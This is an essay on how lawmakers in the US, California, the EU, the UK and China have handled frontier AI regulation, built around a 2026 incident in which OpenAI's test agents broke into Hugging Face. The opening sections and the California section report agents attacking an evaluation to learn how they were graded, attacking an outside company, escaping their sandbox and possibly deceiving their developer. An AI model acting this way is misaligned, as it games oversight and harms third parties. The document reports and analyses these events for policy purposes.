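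The break-in was a potential focusing event by Birkland's definition because it happened at a particular time to particular companies. Coxon's warning did not meet that definition. His post was closer to what Kingdon calls a symbol, which catches on because it expresses what people already vaguely feel. He reported what AI developers believe, and some of them had said similar things for years. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought the post worked because most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher.

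The response to the post was broader, but at first it consisted mostly of statements. Some of the difference arose because Congress was away in August and members were campaigning in September. Some of it is probably due to the kind of event. Drafters can write rules around the facts of an incident, such as a test environment that failed, while a warning about extinction mainly gives people a reason to pay attention.

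Others thought Congress was overreacting. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policies, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Ted Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. A senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a speaker's credibility.

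Congress acted with less panic than the mood suggested. It did not pass a bad law in a hurry, which would have been the dangerous kind of panic. John Kennedy came closest when he tried to pass his kill switch bill in one day, but one senator stopped it. Most members asked for letters, briefings and committees, or promised to act in 2027, which might be too slow but isn't reckless.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues for preparation and says the FRONTIER Act "wasn't a panic bill". The bill's sponsors could introduce a detailed text two days after OpenAI's admission because they had started work on it long before. The three historical cases fit this view. So does the Stop Rogue AI Act, which had less earlier work to draw on and took six weeks to announce.

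A ready draft isn't enough to get a law passed. The AI Incident Reporting Act was ready before anyone knew of the break-in, but it has stayed in committee. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposals by late July, but the politics were unfavourable. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said there was enough support for several AI bills and called the delay "very much a leadership issue". The majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote in the House, so they can keep a bill from a vote even when it has enough supporters.

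Another drawback of a ready draft is that it was written for an earlier problem. The 1962 drug law partly responded to a dispute about prices and useless medicines. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections shortly before the break-in made incident reports a much bigger issue. Companies and campaigners with money can also keep drafts ready for the next warning event. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and that the company intended to use it.

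It is too early to say that the window closed without a law. Congress passed a law about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths and nearly 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Counted from this event, those intervals would end in March and December 2027. Birkland looks for an event's effects over two years. The November elections also changed the politics. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on frontier models.

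The new majority may also make agreement harder, because public alarm can strengthen one side enough that it wants more than the compromise it had already negotiated. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted, is an early sign of this.

### The first weeks after a warning

Lawmakers need facts from sources besides the company involved. OpenAI's disclosure described an attempt to cheat on a test. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. A remedy that only secures the answers would therefore do little to stop agents that want to know how they are graded.

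The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their report on 26 August, 36 days after the admission. It covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI let them in voluntarily and could redact the report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The report was fast and useful, but the next company may refuse to let researchers in.

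METR has since proposed doing such investigations in two stages, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrow early stage would establish basic facts, such as which models were involved and what safeguards were on. In a fuller second stage, lasting weeks or months, investigators would look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. They would also examine whether the agents had deceived people, which the legal classification depends on.

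Hawley's letter to Altman came 50 days after OpenAI's admission, but a committee can start sooner. In the first few days, a chair could ask the company to preserve its records and let outside investigators see them, and could seek a subpoena if it refused. Lau and colleagues reported that a bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, partly to respond quickly to incidents. The caucus can gather contacts and explanations, but because it is informal, it can't compel a company to hand over anything.

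The government had a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022. The board published a well-regarded investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, but it had no subpoena power and no law protecting its existence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telephone companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* contrasts the board with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes under an act of Congress and has lasted about sixty years. An investigator for AI incidents would need a similar law to be reliable, and Congress would have to pass it before the next incident.

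While the facts are coming in, staff can separate the incident from broader fears about AI. The break-in is good evidence that a developer can fail to contain its agents during a test, and that agents can attack outsiders without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone by 2030. A member may believe both, but the larger claim needs its own evidence, and a bill that relies on the break-in should address what went wrong in it.

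Lawmakers can test a bill by asking whether it would have changed what happened. A duty to maintain a kill switch helps only if somebody notices the attack in time to use it. Guidelines for organisations that use AI agents would do more to help OpenAI's customers than to govern a test inside OpenAI. A duty to report loss of control would not have prevented the break-in, but after the first report officials could have warned other developers to check their own test environments. Anthropic's disclosure nine days later suggests such a warning would have been useful.

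The check also helps lawmakers choose among existing drafts. A committee in a hurry could take the incident reporting section of the FRONTIER Act, define "loss of control", restore the whistleblower protections from the June draft and leave the dispute over state law for later. Members would already know most of the text, and staff could mark every clause added since the event for closer reading. Congress could attach a measure that small to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the defence bill. Sponsors may resist, because the popular part of a package helps the unpopular parts pass.

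Finally, while people are still paying attention, leaders can set a date to return to the subject. Opponents of a bill can often win by waiting, and supporters tend to lose interest once the costs become clear. After the July break-in, for instance, a committee could have scheduled a hearing on the independent findings for mid-September and a vote on a reporting bill for the first week after the election. If Congress had passed a law quickly, it could have set a second date about two years later to check the law against the full investigation. By then it would also know whether officials had learned anything useful from the reports.

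## What happened where lawmakers acted early and where they waited

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's frontier AI law had been in force for six months, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year. The British government had promised a law two years earlier and kept postponing it. Republicans in Washington had tried more than once to stop the states from writing their own AI laws. These cases provide some evidence about whether acting early helps, but not much yet, because the laws are new and companies file most of their reports in confidence.

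### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

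Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to help design another law.

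Newsom's complaint about size fits badly with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which also covers only large models and puts its heavier duties only on large companies. That law could also give the public a false sense of security, but Newsom accepted the risk once the duties were lighter.

### From the expert report to SB 53

The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and drew on history, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. A month earlier, Assembly staff still called the risks of frontier models speculative and remote. Models had improved since the veto, but nobody could yet cite an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The burden on developers changed more between the two bills than the evidence did.

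In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the experts' recommendations, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then weakened it. A requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added that month and removed before the final vote, according to CSIS. One version would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, and would have counted a company as "large" at $100 million in revenue, compared with $500 million in the final bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

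In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, another group of experts recommended to Newsom much of what he had vetoed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release if the risk was unreasonable | The company's own published plan | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | None required; the company discloses whether it used one | Testing and verification by licensed auditors |
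| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty | Developer must show it can; the state may order it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |

The possible fines also shrank. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $100 million, the fine could have reached $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

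Opponents of SB 53 repeated the argument made against SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. The objection is weaker against SB 53 because much of what that law requires is paperwork intended to show whether the risks are hypothetical. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

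### What SB 53 has produced

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check the claims, and lawmakers can use the findings in later laws. The law has had less than a year to produce that evidence.

The most visible products of SB 53 are safety plans, but the existence of most of these plans cannot be attributed to the law. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that twelve developers had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary commitments. SB 53 did add a legal penalty for breaking the plans, and it led to at least some new documents. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance plan with four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its promise to explain important changes within 30 days follows the law almost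 word for word.

Zhu also traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions of companies' plans and checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed the important changes. By a strict standard, 64% of these changes were "silent", meaning the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which accepted vague mentions, the figure was 30%. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment.

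An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row, and no other person coded the changes independently. He also counted a change as weaker if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which raises the 75% figure. Several of the revisions predate SB 53, so the figures do not show that the law made companies more or less honest. They do show a gap in the law, which requires a company to justify an important change but not to list what it changed. Readers need that list to notice that a promise has gone, and legislators could require it by adding one sentence to the law.

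Incident reporting has been more disappointing. In February 2026, more than a month after SB 53 took effect, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system, though companies could use an interim contact, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all, Mission Local reported.

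The state's reading is defensible but not certain, since the law's deception clause might apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that this clause requires a report only once it is clear whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that was, but officials often can't know either until they have the details a report would provide.

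Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports companies have filed, because the first summary is due in 2027. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the break-in became public. The Legislature could ask whether OpenAI mentioned this in the confidential risk summaries it has to send the state. If it did, SB 53 worked better than it appears to have.

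### Enforcement and costs in California

In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own plan.

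California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but under much older and more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those incidents may not have been attacks on anyone else.

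Bonta asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, that would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. His request for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models matters much more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

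The lawsuit gives some support to the case for waiting, because a prosecutor was able to investigate and sue under laws written without AI in mind, much as Michael Frank had expected courts to do. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and only after OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public.

The main fear about early state laws was that they would drive companies away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper described this as both about 90% of all US venture capital and three times the total for all other states combined. These figures conflict, because a 90% share would be nine times the rest. On either figure, investors did not abandon California in the law's first year.

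This is good evidence against a mass departure, but SB 53 may still have reduced investment. Moving offices would not have helped developers much anyway, because they can expect California to apply the law to them if they offer their models to Californians. A stricter law might have had a larger effect. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves companies room to experiment because it relies on disclosure and doesn't impose technical requirements or require approval before release. There seems to be no reliable public figure for developers' spending on compliance.

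### California reconsiders

On 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to study several measures from the bill he had vetoed, including outside auditors and a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had just signed SB 813, which creates a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 2027, more than a year after the signing, to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

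The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. Besides the measures in the table, they would let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts also suggest the state might assign auditors to companies. None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

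OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had just had an incident of this kind. A law written around that incident would help with similar attacks but might do little about other kinds of failure.

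The reversal was quick. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS had concluded that kill switches had lost support, because none of the newer state bills it examined included one. It described the bills accurately, but a measure's failure in several legislatures shows only that it was unpopular at the time.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in, which is plausible because the bill counted some near misses as reportable. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. It would also have required OpenAI to have its safety practices audited yearly, but the audits would have begun only in 2026, and the first might not have been finished by July. The bill's kill switch requirement would probably have helped least, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack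 to its own testing, according to KQED.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI instead.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and an early draft also required outside evaluations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much less strict version in December. Enforcement does not start until January 2027, so the law has no results to judge yet.

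Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. The law resembles those in California and New York but also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to KPMG (2026). California had dropped that requirement a year earlier. Illinois may therefore be the first place where people can learn what such audits find and what they cost. That information would be useful to Congress because the FRONTIER Act contains a similar provision.

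According to CSIS, the strictest versions of these bills failed, and those close to what companies already did became law. This pattern can help a sponsor predict which bill will pass, but not which would work.

The three laws were among the earliest frontier AI laws in the country. In September 2026 the lawmakers who wrote them, Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading labs to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and did not think legislation alone would be quick enough.

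### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, with no rules written for general-purpose models. Negotiators had to add them in 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties that autumn and preferred codes of conduct, while two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied for light rules. The Union kept binding duties but gave companies a long time to prepare:

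| Step for general-purpose models | Date |
|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 2023 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 |
| Developers' duties begin | August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them and impose fines | August 2026 |
| Deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2027 |

The European Union acted early, but almost three years still passed between the agreement and the first power to fine anyone. If a legislature waits for a warning and then adopts a similar timetable, the harm could occur before regulators can issue fines.

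Other parts of the AI Act's timetable were also tight. A code of practice explaining how developers could comply was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. That month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants would be delayed until as late as December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until as late as August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed for these uses were also late.

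The proposal did not change the start date for general-purpose models, so it does not show that early rules for frontier AI failed. It does support the narrower conclusion that legislators who pass duties before anyone has written the standards may have to move the deadline. Lobbying and unfinished work both added pressure to move it, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

Most leading US developers signed the EU's code of practice, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety plans and every update. The public sees much less of this information, so the code's benefit is hard to measure.

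Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral, the best-known European developer, an F for its safety framework, while Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+. The institute campaigns for strict rules, and it published the grades in July, a month before the Commission could fine companies. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California can. It has had that power for only four months, so the effect on companies can't be measured yet.

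### Congress and the attempts to block state laws

Congress waited, and some of its members tried to stop the states from acting. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. If the moratorium had survived, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53, and there would be almost no American record of early action to examine.

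Republican leaders considered putting a similar ban in the annual defence bill that autumn. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without the ban. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. According to CSIS, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

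Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The three frontier laws that states have passed so far closely resemble one another, although supporters of preemption worry about 50 different sets of rules.

Waiting gave Congress some advantages. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could borrow California's definitions and fill some of the gaps in them. Even without a law, the federal government also learned about models. By mid-2026, its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with five developers to test models before release.

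The drawback became obvious that summer. Officials depended on what OpenAI volunteered about the break-in, and the administration had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models because it had no law designed for the purpose. A government without a frontier AI law can still restrict AI, but it is likely to do so suddenly and with powers that Congress wrote for something else.

### The United Kingdom

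Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill. Ministers then missed several expected dates for a bill. In June 2025 The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. In spring 2026 campaigners were still collecting MPs' signatures calling for the promised rules.

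Adding copyright probably lengthened the delay, because musicians, newspapers and publishers all have a stake in it, while rules on dangerous models affect a handful of companies. The sponsors of the American draft, by contrast, split their package into separate bills.

The UK built expertise while it waited. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and publishes research on them, and Arnold and Llerena call it a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers as well. This resembles the preparation Winter and Bullock recommend. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and it cannot order a developer to change one. If it found something alarming, ministers would have to find a legal power to act on it.

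### China

China acted early on a different danger. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to control prohibited content, and influential services to undergo a security assessment. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in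 such an authoritative outlet.

American politicians who oppose regulation often say that China will race ahead without any. Beijing's statements are only moderate evidence against that claim, because it has announced an intention but published no law. The timing also does not show that the fear expressed in *Qiushi* caused the planning agency's announcement, since both may reflect a decision party leaders had already made. There will be no outcome to measure until Beijing publishes a text and officials apply it to a Chinese developer.

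### Why the comparison can't isolate timing

California and the European Union acted early while Congress and the UK waited, but they differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison to show which approach worked better. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so the state's prosecutors have legal power over them that British ministers lack. The European Act is also far broader than California's SB 53, so any difference in results could come from what the laws require rather than when legislators passed them.

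What lawmakers do in one place also affects other places. People in London can read a safety plan that OpenAI publishes because of California law, and Congress can copy a definition from Sacramento. Lawmakers who wait benefit from this earlier work, so waiting looks better than it would if everyone waited.

None of these jurisdictions has experienced the kind of catastrophe these laws are meant to prevent, and a year or two without one is too short a period to compare them. People can count steps toward safety, such as plans and reports, but a company could produce plenty of both while its models became more dangerous.

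Researchers could still use Zhu's method to compare how developers revised their plans before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and see whether those covered by its heavier duties became slower to weaken their promises than smaller developers did. The result would be rough because there are only about a dozen developers, and the break-in would complicate it because it gave every company a new reason to revise its plan after July.
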